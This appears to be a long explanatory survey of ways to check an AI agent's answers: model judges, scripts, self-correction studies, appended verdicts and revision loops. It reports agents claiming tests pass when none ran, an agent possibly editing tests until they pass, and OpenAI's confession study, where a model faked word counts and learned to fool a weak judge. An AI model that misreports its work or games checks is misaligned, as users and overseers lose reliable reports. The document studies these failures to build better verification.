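The pilot is more useful as a record of what scripts and judges each caught. Gates rejected work 24 times, and eight of those rejections led to a changed answer that the system accepted. The judge that checked intermediate and final answers rejected three, and one of those rejections led to an accepted change. In that case it had caught placeholder text where an answer should have been, which three lines of code could also have caught. A separate judge rejected all five plans it reviewed because they didn't guarantee what a search would find,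 which no plan can do. The judges used the same small model as the agent.

Afoud and Wu draw a sensible rule from this for building a checker, which is to run a model judge during development and write a script to detect each error it catches repeatedly. The judge is then left to catch work that is well-formed but unsupported. The pilot does not show how well a judge does this, because the small model never gave a confidently wrong answer. Larger models did give such answers in informal trials, and the judge rejected some that had passed every gate.

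### A separate checker with the full conversation

Kang and colleagues tested a model checker with better evidence in a system called PolicyGuard. It checks tool calls before they run, not finished answers, but the comparison between checkers is useful here. The agents handle customer service for a simulated airline. Before an agent changes a booking or issues a refund, a separate model call reads the conversation, the company's policy and a checklist, then either allows the tool call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

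The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 on 50 airline tasks. The score is the percentage of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts, so each task accounts for two points.

| Check before each change | Right in all four attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| The agent reviews its own call, with policy and checklist | 50% |
| Fixed scripts that see only the call | 52% |
| Separate GPT-5.4 mini, policy only | 44% |
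| Separate GPT-5.4 mini, policy and checklist | 52% |
| Separate GPT-5.4, policy only | 48% |
| Separate GPT-5.4, policy and checklist | 58% |

With a checklist, the smaller checker kept half of the 12-point gain and cut the cost of a trial by about 13%. Without the checklist, it did slightly worse than no checker. A checklist seems to be a cheap way to help a weak checker, though with only 50 tasks, several of these differences could be due to chance.

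A separate call to the same model also gained three times as much as asking the agent to review itself, when both used the same policy and checklist. Kang and colleagues made this comparison only with GPT-5.4. The full system, again with the same model as agent and checker, gained 6 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The checker needed the conversation. When the researchers removed it from a checker that otherwise had only the policy, none of 104 runs on tasks that required a change succeeded, compared with 26% when the checker could read it. Without the conversation, the checker could not determine whether the customer had confirmed a booking, so it had no basis for letting the agent proceed. Similarly, a checker for the date parser needs the original request to determine whether the repair is the one the developer asked for.

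A checker's false alarms can do more harm than the errors it prevents. The fixed scripts lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 72% to 58%, mainly by blocking legitimate changes. PolicyGuard also has a gap that matters for finished answers, because an agent that promises a refund but never calls the refund tool doesn't trigger the check.

### Rereading an answer without new evidence

The simplest check is to ask the model to review its answer. Whether this works has been in dispute since 2023, when Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback on whether they were right. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), critics also pointed out that some earlier successes had depended on access to the correct answers, which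 a deployed agent doesn't have.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a review by Kamoi and colleagues, concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available, and that training with a lot of data can also make it work. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the 2024 review found no successful case that relied only on feedback from a prompted model, except in tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

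Stav and colleagues looked for such tasks by asking five models to revise their answers without tools or hints, then counting how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 as percentages of all questions.

| Task | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a logical formula | 75.64% | 17.90% | 0.00% | 93.59% |
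| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.00% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 34.50% |
| Expert knowledge, multiple choice | 11.00% | 11.00% | 8.50% | 13.50% |

A logical formula is hard to satisfy, but anyone can check a proposed solution line by line. On these formulas, revision removed many errors without making any correct answers wrong. On the hard reasoning questions, the same model lost more than a third of its correct answers, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. On the expert questions, it changed most of its few correct answers, many of which were probably guesses.

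The other models showed similar differences between tasks. On the logical formulas, revision removed an average of 65.66% of errors, and no model turned more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Among the hard reasoning problems, the gain was larger for types that two other models had rated as easier to verify (rank correlation of 0.65). The study did not cover writing code.

These results contradict Huang and colleagues less than they first appear to. A logical formula contains everything needed to check the solution, so the model has the evidence even without a tool. But rereading an answer that says "all tests pass" won't show whether the tests ran. If the checker also has the code, it can check some other claims by reading it, such as that the parser rejects 31 February.

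Models also correct fewer errors when the text appears to be their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a model's own partly written answer or in a message from the user, and let the model continue. For example, a model would correct a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but carry on after the same error in its own answer. Tsui defined the blind spot as the relative drop in success rate when the error was in the model's answer instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special reasoning training.

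This favors a checker with fresh context, which receives the draft as a document to examine rather than as its own unfinished work. But the planted errors were often easy to spot. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Fresh context alone should therefore bring only a modest improvement.

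Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, check themselves constantly. Tsui found that almost all examples in two training datasets from such models contained words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "but", while most examples in ordinary training data contained none. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, even in models not trained on such examples.

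However, a model can check its work often without finding many errors. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied four reasoning models on competition mathematics and separated changes of strategy from rechecks, in which the model verifies a result it already has. About 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. When the researchers' system interrupted rechecks of a kind that had rarely found errors, the models used up to 20.3% fewer tokens (the units of text that determine cost) with about the same accuracy.

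Rechecking a correct step should confirm it, so a high confirmation rate doesn't by itself show that rechecking fails. The detection rate would be more informative. But the models reflected most on the easiest of the four problem sets, which suggests that they don't focus their checking where errors are likely. *First Try Matters* (2025) also found more reflection on easier problems than on harder ones. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that longer self-correction can be associated with lower accuracy in small models.

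Luo and colleagues' agents, by contrast, gained 25 points after their first solution. Their tasks were different, and their first solutions were often wrong, so there was more to correct. They could also run commands and read the output, which gave them information that wasn't in the draft. A hook also gives the agent new information if it returns "1 of 42 tests fails", but not if it returns "please check your answer again".

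### Favoring its own work and sharing another model's mistakes

A model that judges drafts may prefer its own, which researchers call self-preference. This bias is easy to overestimate because a model that can't solve a problem will probably also fail to see that its answer is wrong, and it would be just as likely to accept the same wrong answer from any other source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as the extra probability that a judge favors its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model. A fair test compares how the judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats wrong answers from a model of about equal ability.

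Models' bias toward their own answers varies a lot, and some models rate their own work more harshly than other judges do. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. Removing the author's name doesn't reliably fix this. Earlier experiments described in *UDA* found that large models favored their own answers more when the answers were anonymous, while small models did so more when names were visible.

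In most of this research, a judge chooses between two answers or scores them. A hook's checker usually judges one draft, so the percentages don't apply directly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also lists other biases of model judges, which can favor an answer for its length or tone. Both of these biases could favor a confident, detailed report of work that never happened.

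Using a different model as the checker removes self-preference in the strict sense, but it doesn't remove the mistakes that both models make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Some agreement is inevitable with only a few options, but that doesn't explain the vote's poor result as easily.

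Models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one question set, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so replacing both the agent and the checker with stronger models might make them less independent. A smaller comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers to science questions, but there were few shared errors and the result wasn't statistically significant.

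These experiments measured models answering questions, and their results may not apply to checking. A model that would have written the same faulty date parser might still see the fault when it reads the code. Measuring the detection rate separately for each pairing of answering model and checker would show whether it does. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) separates models checking their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families.

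The benefit of a second checker depends mainly on how much its misses overlap with the first checker's. Suppose two checkers each detect 60% of wrong drafts, and the hook reports an error if either finds one. If their misses are independent, together they detect 84%. If they miss exactly the same drafts, they still detect 60%, and the second checker adds only extra work and perhaps false alarms. If each checker also flags 10% of correct drafts, and these false alarms are independent, together they flag 19%.

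Giving the second checker different evidence probably reduces the overlap more effectively than choosing one from a different company. In the running example, the test script finds the failing test regardless of any model's assessment of the code. A model that reads the developer's request and the code changes could then look for what the tests leave out, such as a date format that she mentioned but none of the 42 tests uses.

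## Appending a verdict to the answer

An appended verdict appears next to the unchanged draft and helps only if it gives the user something she can use. Experiments with warnings and expressions of doubt suggest that the verdict's form matters a lot.

### The case for leaving the draft alone

Suppose the failing test in the running example has failed for weeks because the developer's laptop lacks a time-zone file. She knows this, but neither the agent nor the checker has that information. She reads "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass" and, below it, "41 of 42 tests pass. `test_time_zone` fails." The agent's report was wrong, but she recognises the test and correctly accepts the repair. If the agent had received the verdict as an instruction to continue, it might have spent ten minutes on the missing file or changed the test until it passed.

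Users often know things that are not in any file, and an appended verdict lets them apply that knowledge. It also can't damage a correct answer. If 63 of 100 drafts are correct and the checker flags 10% of those, about six correct drafts get a false warning. The user loses some time on each but still has the right answer. If the agent revised those drafts instead, it could make them wrong.

Appending a verdict also leaves less new text to check. A revised answer can contain new errors and needs another check, while a verdict adds a line or two that a script can often write directly from test output.

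The developer also learns what this agent tends to get wrong. After a month in which most warnings concerned claims about tests, she will read such claims more carefully, even when the hook isn't running.

The main drawback is that the error stays in the answer and the user has to deal with it. That is reasonable to ask of a developer who can open the failing test, but much less reasonable to ask of someone who asked a medical question because she didn't know the answer.

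### One mark for the answer or one for each claim

An agent might report that it fixed the parser, updated the documentation and passed all the tests. A single "error found" below the report leaves the developer to work out which claim is wrong. Marking each claim separately avoids this, as Google did in its Gemini app.

Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* describes the feature. The user opened a menu under a response and chose "Double-check response", so this was a check on request and not a hook. The app then searched the web for text related to each statement and coloured the statements:

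- Green meant that the search had found content that was likely similar, with a link.
- Orange meant that the search had found content that was likely different, or nothing relevant.
- No colour meant that there was too little information to judge, or that the statement wasn't factual.

Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, reports that while the search ran, the app displayed the current step, such as "Evaluating Gemini's statements".

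The colours were easy to read but combined results that a user would want to distinguish. An orange sentence might be false or might be true but obscure. Green could mislead too, because content shown as similar may contradict Gemini's statement, as Google warned in its *Gemini Apps FAQ*. The check also skipped code and some tables, which stayed uncoloured whether or not they were accurate.

Google appears to have dropped the feature. The help article still explained it in March 2026, but by October 2026 Google had retitled the article *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and removed the instructions. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app do not announce a removal between late September 2025 and 29 July 2026, so the edited article is the only sign of it. The app can still show links to related sources, but users have to compare the answer with those sources themselves.

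Checking claims one by one also produces more false alarms. If correct reports contain ten claims each and the checker wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, independently of each other, about 18% of those reports will carry at least one warning. A designer can reduce false alarms by checking only the claims that affect what the user does next. For a coding agent, those are usually the claims that the work is complete and that the tests pass.

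### Findings that come with reasons

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, has a check that returns reasons along with its result. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the software converts it into rules in formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, from the documentation of Amazon's cloud division, explains how the check then treats an answer:

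1. Several language models independently translate the question and answer into logical statements. If an employee writes that she works full-time and has been with the company for 18 months, those facts become premises. The chatbot's reply that she is eligible for parental leave becomes a claim.
2. A solver, which is a program that carries out logical proofs, compares the claim with the rules. If the rule is that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible, the solver proves the claim.

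The proof is mathematically sound, but it applies to the translation, and language models can translate badly.

The check returns one of seven findings for each claim it extracts. The table pairs each finding with a notice that a designer could write for this chatbot.

| Finding | Meaning | Possible notice |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules prove the claim | "This matches the leave policy for full-time staff with 18 months' service." |
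| Invalid | The claim contradicts the rules | "This conflicts with the leave policy. Full-time staff with more than 12 months' service are eligible." |
| Satisfiable | The claim is true under some conditions | "The policy confirms this for full-time staff. Do you work full-time?" |
| Impossible | The premises conflict, or the rules do | "Your question describes you as both full-time and part-time." |
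| Translation ambiguous | The models disagreed about the meaning | "Do you mean your time in this job or with the company?" |
| Too complex | The text exceeded the processing limits | "We could not check this answer." |
| No translations | Nothing in the text matched the policy | "The leave policy does not cover this answer, so we did not check it." |

A satisfiable finding works well as an appended verdict because it includes one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. The employee knows which scenario describes her, so she can quickly settle a question that a language model would have to guess at.

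The findings depend heavily on the rules. Suppose an employee with eight months' service asks about leave and the chatbot wrongly tells her that she is eligible. If the company has only the rule above, the finding will be "satisfiable", not "invalid", because the rule grants leave to people with longer service but doesn't exclude anyone else. The company would need a second rule that excludes people with shorter service.

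A single label for the whole answer can also hide the most useful finding. AWS suggests labeling the answer with its most severe finding, but ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than a contradiction. An answer with one ambiguous claim and one that contradicts the rules would then be labeled "ambiguous". The user might rephrase her question without learning that part of the answer was wrong.

The check doesn't block answers itself, but leaves that decision to the customer's software. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends rewriting an invalid answer and blocking it if several rewrites fail, though it also allows showing "the best response with a warning" at that point. AWS therefore treats an appended warning mostly as a last resort for answers that contradict the rules, which makes sense for a chatbot whose users can't read those rules.

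AWS announced the product's general availability in August 2025 (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*) and added tools for improving a policy's rules in June 2026 (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*). In October 2026, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* still listed it as available, in six regions and for US English only. It can check a response only after the model has finished writing it.

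### Doubt in words, numbers or evidence

The simplest verdict is a phrase of doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a pre-registered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine built on a language model. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

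An appended verdict usually comes from a checker rather than the agent that wrote the answer, so its wording tends to be impersonal. The experiment didn't test verdicts from a separate checker, but it gives designers a reason to expect little effect from a mild line such as "This answer may contain errors."

People also don't become suspicious just because an answer contains no statement of confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 participants each saw 106 trivia questions with only the opening words of a model's response, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on it. They relied heavily on the model's answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty.

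In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and readers' confidence in them. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. To measure readers' confidence, they showed 301 people questions with the model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which got 55%, 50% and 63% of the selected questions right.

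The 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. The other 179 saw explanations in nine versions, which combined three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

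These models are old, but the result is about readers, who have probably changed less. For a coding agent, it suggests that a long, detailed work report can make a developer more confident that all tests pass, whether or not they do. A one-line verdict at the bottom would have to counteract that added confidence. Steyvers and colleagues expressed doubt at the start of the explanation, and a harness that holds back the answer could likewise put the verdict first.

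Probabilities are more precise than phrases, but only if they measure what the user thinks they measure. AWS's check returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, the share of translating models that agreed on the meaning of the text. A claim can break the rules and still score 1.0, and a user who saw "confidence: 100%" beside the answer would think the claim was correct.

To state a probability honestly, a team needs a record of its checker's past results. It could then write, "About 8 in 10 reports that pass this check are correct." It would have to measure the checker again after each change to the agent.

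Even accurate numbers can affect people in unexpected ways. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers as they used a tool that gave them estimates to plan their work. The effects varied with how the tool presented uncertainty, and they did not closely match the researchers' predictions that finer-grained estimates would increase trust and reliance and that ranges would reduce them.

Showing the evidence seems better because the user can then check the verdict herself, but the research is mixed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer. Explanations can also make people rely more on advice without improving their decisions.

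These results probably differ because some evidence is much easier to check. A link to a 40-page specification looks reassuring, but few people will open it. The name of a failing test, with the expected date and the date the parser returned, takes five seconds to read. A verdict should include the deciding evidence, short enough to read on the spot, and a link to the rest.

### Marking passes and saying what passed

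A designer who shows only failures leaves the user to decide how to interpret reports that carry no warning. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues studied this situation with news headlines and found what they called the implied truth effect. When some false headlines carried a warning, people found the unmarked false headlines more credible, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked them. The effect disappeared when some true headlines were also labeled as true.

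For a verification hook, some of that extra trust is justified. Suppose an agent's reports are correct 63% of the time, and its checker flags 60% of wrong reports and 10% of correct ones. A report that passes the check is then 79% likely to be correct. But if the checker runs on only half of the reports, because it times out or some turns end without a check, reports without a warning are correct only about 70% of the time, and the user can't tell which of them the checker examined.

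A check can be skipped without anyone noticing. In one of AWS's interfaces, the automated reasoning check skips any request that contains only untagged text. The request still succeeds without an error, and the only sign of the skipped check is a usage count of zero, which AWS advises customers to look for. Software that treats "no findings" as a pass would show these answers as checked even though none of them were.

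Marking answers that pass a check helps users tell them from unchecked ones, but it can also give users false confidence. In Luo and colleagues' study, only about half of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were correct, so a green tick labelled "verified" would have appeared on the incorrect ones too.

The best remedy is to describe the check. The table compares bare labels with fuller notices for the date parser.

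| What the hook did | Bare label | Fuller notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests, and all passed | "Verified" | "42 of 42 tests pass after the last edit. None of them covers two-digit years." |
| Ran the tests, and one failed | "Error found" | "42 tests run, 1 failed: `test_leap_day` expected 29 February and got 1 March." |
| Asked a second model to read the changes | "Verified" | "A second model read the code changes and found no fault. It did not run the code." |
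| Tried to run the tests, but they didn't start | No label | "The tests did not start, so nobody has checked this report." |

A script can write most of these from its own output. The remark about two-digit years is harder to write because it requires comparing the tests with the developer's request. If the hook doesn't make that comparison, the notice should mention only the tests.

AWS gives an example of a pass that covers less than it seems to. Someone writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the school's policy accepts doctor's notes and the formal rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may return "valid". It will probably also list the fake note among the parts of the text it couldn't translate, but users won't see that if the designer displays only "valid".

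An inconclusive result also needs careful wording, as an experiment with AI fact-checks shows. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested how ChatGPT's fact-checks affected people's belief in political headlines and willingness to share them. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but reading its checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while reading human-written checks did.

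The verdicts did some harm that the average doesn't show. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and they believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them. The study used one version of ChatGPT and one prompt, and it tested headlines rather than work reports. Still, a designer shouldn't expect users to treat "unsure" as neutral. "The tests did not start" makes it much clearer to the developer than "unsure" does that the claim still has no support.

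### A report that the agent makes on itself

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers and then writes a "confession", a verdict on its own answer. A system message asks it to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note anything that was uncertain. A hook could send that request and show the confession to the user.

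OpenAI trains the model to confess honestly rather than simply asking it to. The main answer is rewarded for many things, including correctness, style and helpfulness, and this can teach a model to hide a shortcut. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it. In a January 2026 follow-up quoted by Willison (2026), four OpenAI researchers compared this to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards the model for turning itself in and lets it keep what it gained by cheating.

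In one example, the user wanted a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence to make it look as if it had counted, but the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it hadn't met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Based on OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all answers, including those that followed instructions. If so, the model failed to confess for a larger share of the answers that broke instructions. That share would be 8.8% if half of all answers broke instructions and 22% if a fifth did.

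OpenAI also tried training with a weak judge. The model learned to fool it in the main answer, so apparent accuracy rose while true accuracy fell. An equally weak judge graded the confessions, but they became more honest during the same training, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all of its failures. Admitting the deception was apparently an easier way to earn the reward than making up another lie to hide it.

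Most of the failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This limits what a confession can add to a work report. An agent that skipped the tests could admit skipping them, but it couldn't report that 1 of 42 fails, because it wouldn't know.

Showing confessions to users might also make the confessions less reliable over time. If users give lower ratings to answers that come with an admission of failure, and the developer trains the next model on those ratings, the confession would affect the reward for the answer, which OpenAI's method avoids. OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring models and describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

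### Too many warnings, and warnings nobody can settle

Every warning takes users time to check, and false warnings also make them less likely to read later ones. Suppose the agent's reports are correct 90% of the time and the checker has the same rates as before. In 100 reports, the developer sees 15 warnings, of which 9 are false. If she spends five minutes on each, she spends 75 minutes to find six errors. If she gets tired of this and ignores half of the warnings at random, she finds only 30% of the wrong reports instead of 60%.

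Removing predictable false alarms is a better way to reduce warnings than raising the checker's threshold, which also hides real errors. The hook could run the tests before the agent starts work and later report only the tests that passed then and fail now. The developer with the missing time-zone file would see no warning about it and would notice a new failure more easily. A designer could also show failed tests prominently and put a model's warnings about the code behind a link, since those are more likely to be mistaken.

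A harder problem is that a user who takes the warning seriously may not be able to tell whether it is right. Even experts find this difficult. In *NewsBench* (2026), specialists who judged whether claims in AI-written news were factual agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An AI judge tended to reject claims that the specialists accepted. A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these disputed cases and found that 60% of the judge's objections were correct or involved a real ambiguity. In one case, a report stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

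The label "disputed" next to that sentence doesn't help a user much by itself. "Some restrictions remain", with a link to the remaining restriction, would let her correct the sentence herself. This works whenever the disagreement depends on a fact the user can look up or already knows, such as whether she works full-time.

Some disagreements can't be reduced that far. If a second model objects to how the date parser handles historical calendars, a developer who has never studied them has two confident opinions and no way to choose between them. She will probably go with whichever sounds better, or ask the agent, which wrote one of them. The appended verdict describes the disagreement accurately, but she still needs someone or something else to resolve it.

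## Revising the answer before it is shown

When a verdict is appended to an answer, the user has to decide what to do about the error. Revision is meant to remove the error before the user sees the answer. Whether the answers improve depends on how often revision fixes errors and how often it damages answers that were already right.

### The case for repairing the answer

The developer in the running example asked for a working date parser. If the agent reports that all tests pass and a note below corrects this to say that one fails, she has accurate information, but the job still isn't finished. She will almost certainly reply "fix it". If the harness can predict that reply, it can send the failing test back to the agent before showing her the answer. The agent still has the request, the files and its own edits in its prompt, while she may have moved on to something else.

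Many users won't reply to a warning. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who read "I'm not sure, but..." still accepted some wrong answers. A manager who asks an agent to summarise a contract probably does so because she isn't going to read it. If the summary comes with a warning, she knows it may be wrong but still doesn't have a better one.

The case for revising an answer instead of adding a warning is even stronger when the answer has many readers. If an agent writes a help page for 200 customers, one successful revision means that none of them has to decide whether to believe a warning.

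All of this assumes that the verdict is right and the repair works. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied repaired only about half of the errors they detected.

### Returning the verdict to the agent

There are two ways to revise an answer. The harness can return the verdict to the agent, which then does more work and answers again, or it can have a separate editor rewrite the text. Returning the verdict works like this in a harness that holds back the draft:

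1. The hook runs the 42 tests, and `test_leap_day` fails.
2. The hook prevents the agent from stopping and returns a reason, such as "`test_leap_day` expected 29 February and got 1 March. The command record contains no test run."
3. The harness adds the reason to the prompt, after the request, the agent's edits and the draft.
4. The agent changes the leap-year rule and runs the tests.
5. The agent writes a new answer, and the hook runs again.
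6. The loop ends when the hook finds no error or the agent has used up its attempts.

Claude Code's `/goal` command is a shortcut for this. A developer gives it a condition, and according to Anthropic, it sets up a Stop hook for the session in which a model judges whether the agent can stop. This check is a single model call, so it can't run the tests.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this loop. A model answered a question, searched Google, read a short extract from the top page and wrote down what was wrong with its answer. It then answered again, for up to three rounds, stopping early if two corrections in a row left the answer unchanged. On three sets of 500 questions, the loop raised ChatGPT's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 7.7 points with search and 2.3 points without it. An older model, text-davinci-003,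 gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it.

The written criticism also helped. Gou and colleagues compared their loop with generating new answers from scratch and keeping the best one. Both methods used the reference answers to recognise errors. Revising in response to criticism gave 4.5 and 3.3 percentage points more exact matches for the two models. A hook should therefore return the name of the failing test and the two dates, because an agent that reads only "error found" has to guess what to change.

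Luo and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for this mechanism, although their agents ran their own checks without a hook. All ten agents improved by 14.6 to 36.5 percentage points between their first complete solution and their last. In one example, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. When it tried the script on an address with a port number, it got the error `database "db:5432" does not exist` because its code had mistaken the host and port for the database's name. The agent stopped parsing the address by hand, then tested both the wait and the command that runs after it.

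The agents that repaired more of their detected errors also had higher final accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. Better repair might raise accuracy by less than this correlation suggests, because a strong agent is likely to be good at both the task and the repair.

### Having a separate editor rewrite the text

A separate editor is a model call that receives the draft and the verdict and returns new text. It suits text-only answers, such as a biography or a summary, because the agent doesn't have to do any more work to revise them.

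Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used one model for the draft, the checks and the rewrite, but gave it separate prompts. Their example asks for politicians born in New York:

1. The model drafts a list that includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions to check it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
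3. It answers each question in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft. The answer here is Chicago.
4. It rewrites the list without her.

The new prompts matter because the model tends to repeat an error from its draft when the draft is in the prompt. In biographies by Llama 65B, an automatic fact-checker found support for 55.9% of the facts in the original drafts. That share rose to 60.8% when the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt, and to 63.7% when it answered each question in a separate prompt. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised the share to 71.4%.

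Without outside data, a model using Chain-of-Verification has only its own knowledge to draw on, so it may confirm a wrong answer (*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026).

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) looks for outside evidence instead. The system writes questions about the draft, searches the web for each one and picks the most relevant passage. A model then decides whether the passage and the draft imply different answers to the question. The system edits the draft only if they do, and changes as little as it can. It rejects unusually large edits and returns up to five passages as evidence for the final text.

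Human raters judged the language model PaLM's answers to factual questions before and after revision. The share of sentences fully supported by the evidence rose modestly, from 35.4% to 43.4%, and 90% of the revisions kept the original intent.

The decision about disagreement mattered. In a test without it, the editor changed a sentence about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef from "ocean currents" to "ballast water", although the passage said only that ballast water spreads marine species in general. Later papers, including *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), still compare newer editors with RARR.

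Microsoft offers an editor of this kind as a service called groundedness correction. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, announced a preview in September 2024, and Microsoft still labelled the service a preview in May 2026. A developer sends the service a text and its source documents, and the service returns a corrected text in a separate field, so the developer's software can show either version or both. The service supports only English.

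In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a medical summary gives the patient's name as Kevin, but the name in the source is Jane, so the service changes Kevin to Jane. The summary now matches the source, but it could still be wrong. If the hospital's software had attached the wrong patient's record, the service would have replaced a correct name with a wrong one. Microsoft doesn't promise perfect results, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*.

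In another of Microsoft's examples, the corrected answer omits a date, which is a less obvious problem. A customer asks for the current interest rate, and the draft answer is 5%. The source gives the rate as 4.5% as of July 2024, and the corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%." A customer who reads this in 2026 can't tell that the figure is two years old.

### Correct answers that revision makes wrong

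When a check wrongly flags a correct answer, revision can replace it with a wrong one. RARR made this mistake with a correct statement that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. Its search found a page inviting people to watch the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and its editor changed NBC to MeTV.

On one of Gou and colleagues' question sets, the loop raised ChatGPT's exact-match score from 51.8% to 62.0%. When the researchers used the reference answers to revise only wrong answers, the score was 69.6%. The loop therefore lost 7.6 points by revising answers that were already right.

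The revision loop can lower accuracy even when the model has a tool. On one set of maths problems, text-davinci-003 wrote programs that gave the right answer 84.0% of the time, and revision with a code interpreter lowered this to 80.7%. An interpreter can show that a program runs and what it prints, but a program based on a misreading of the question can also run without errors.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted both kinds of change in 29 models that revised their answers without new evidence. The table gives three of the results. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and GSM8K of school maths problems.

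| Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 381 | 44 | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 130 | 44 | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 122 | 159 | 5.4% |

Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points, even though it turned almost a fifth of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. The model started at only 17.4%, so it had many errors to fix and few correct answers to lose. Overall, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a causal-reasoning task. A hook that returns a failing test should do better, because it gives the model new evidence.

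The wording of the revision request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five revision prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, while prompts that pushed harder for a new answer added more harmful changes than helpful ones. A hook should therefore return a reason that gives the evidence and allows the agent to keep its answer. For example, "The record contains no test run; if you ran the tests, name the command" is safer than "Your answer is wrong. Correct it."

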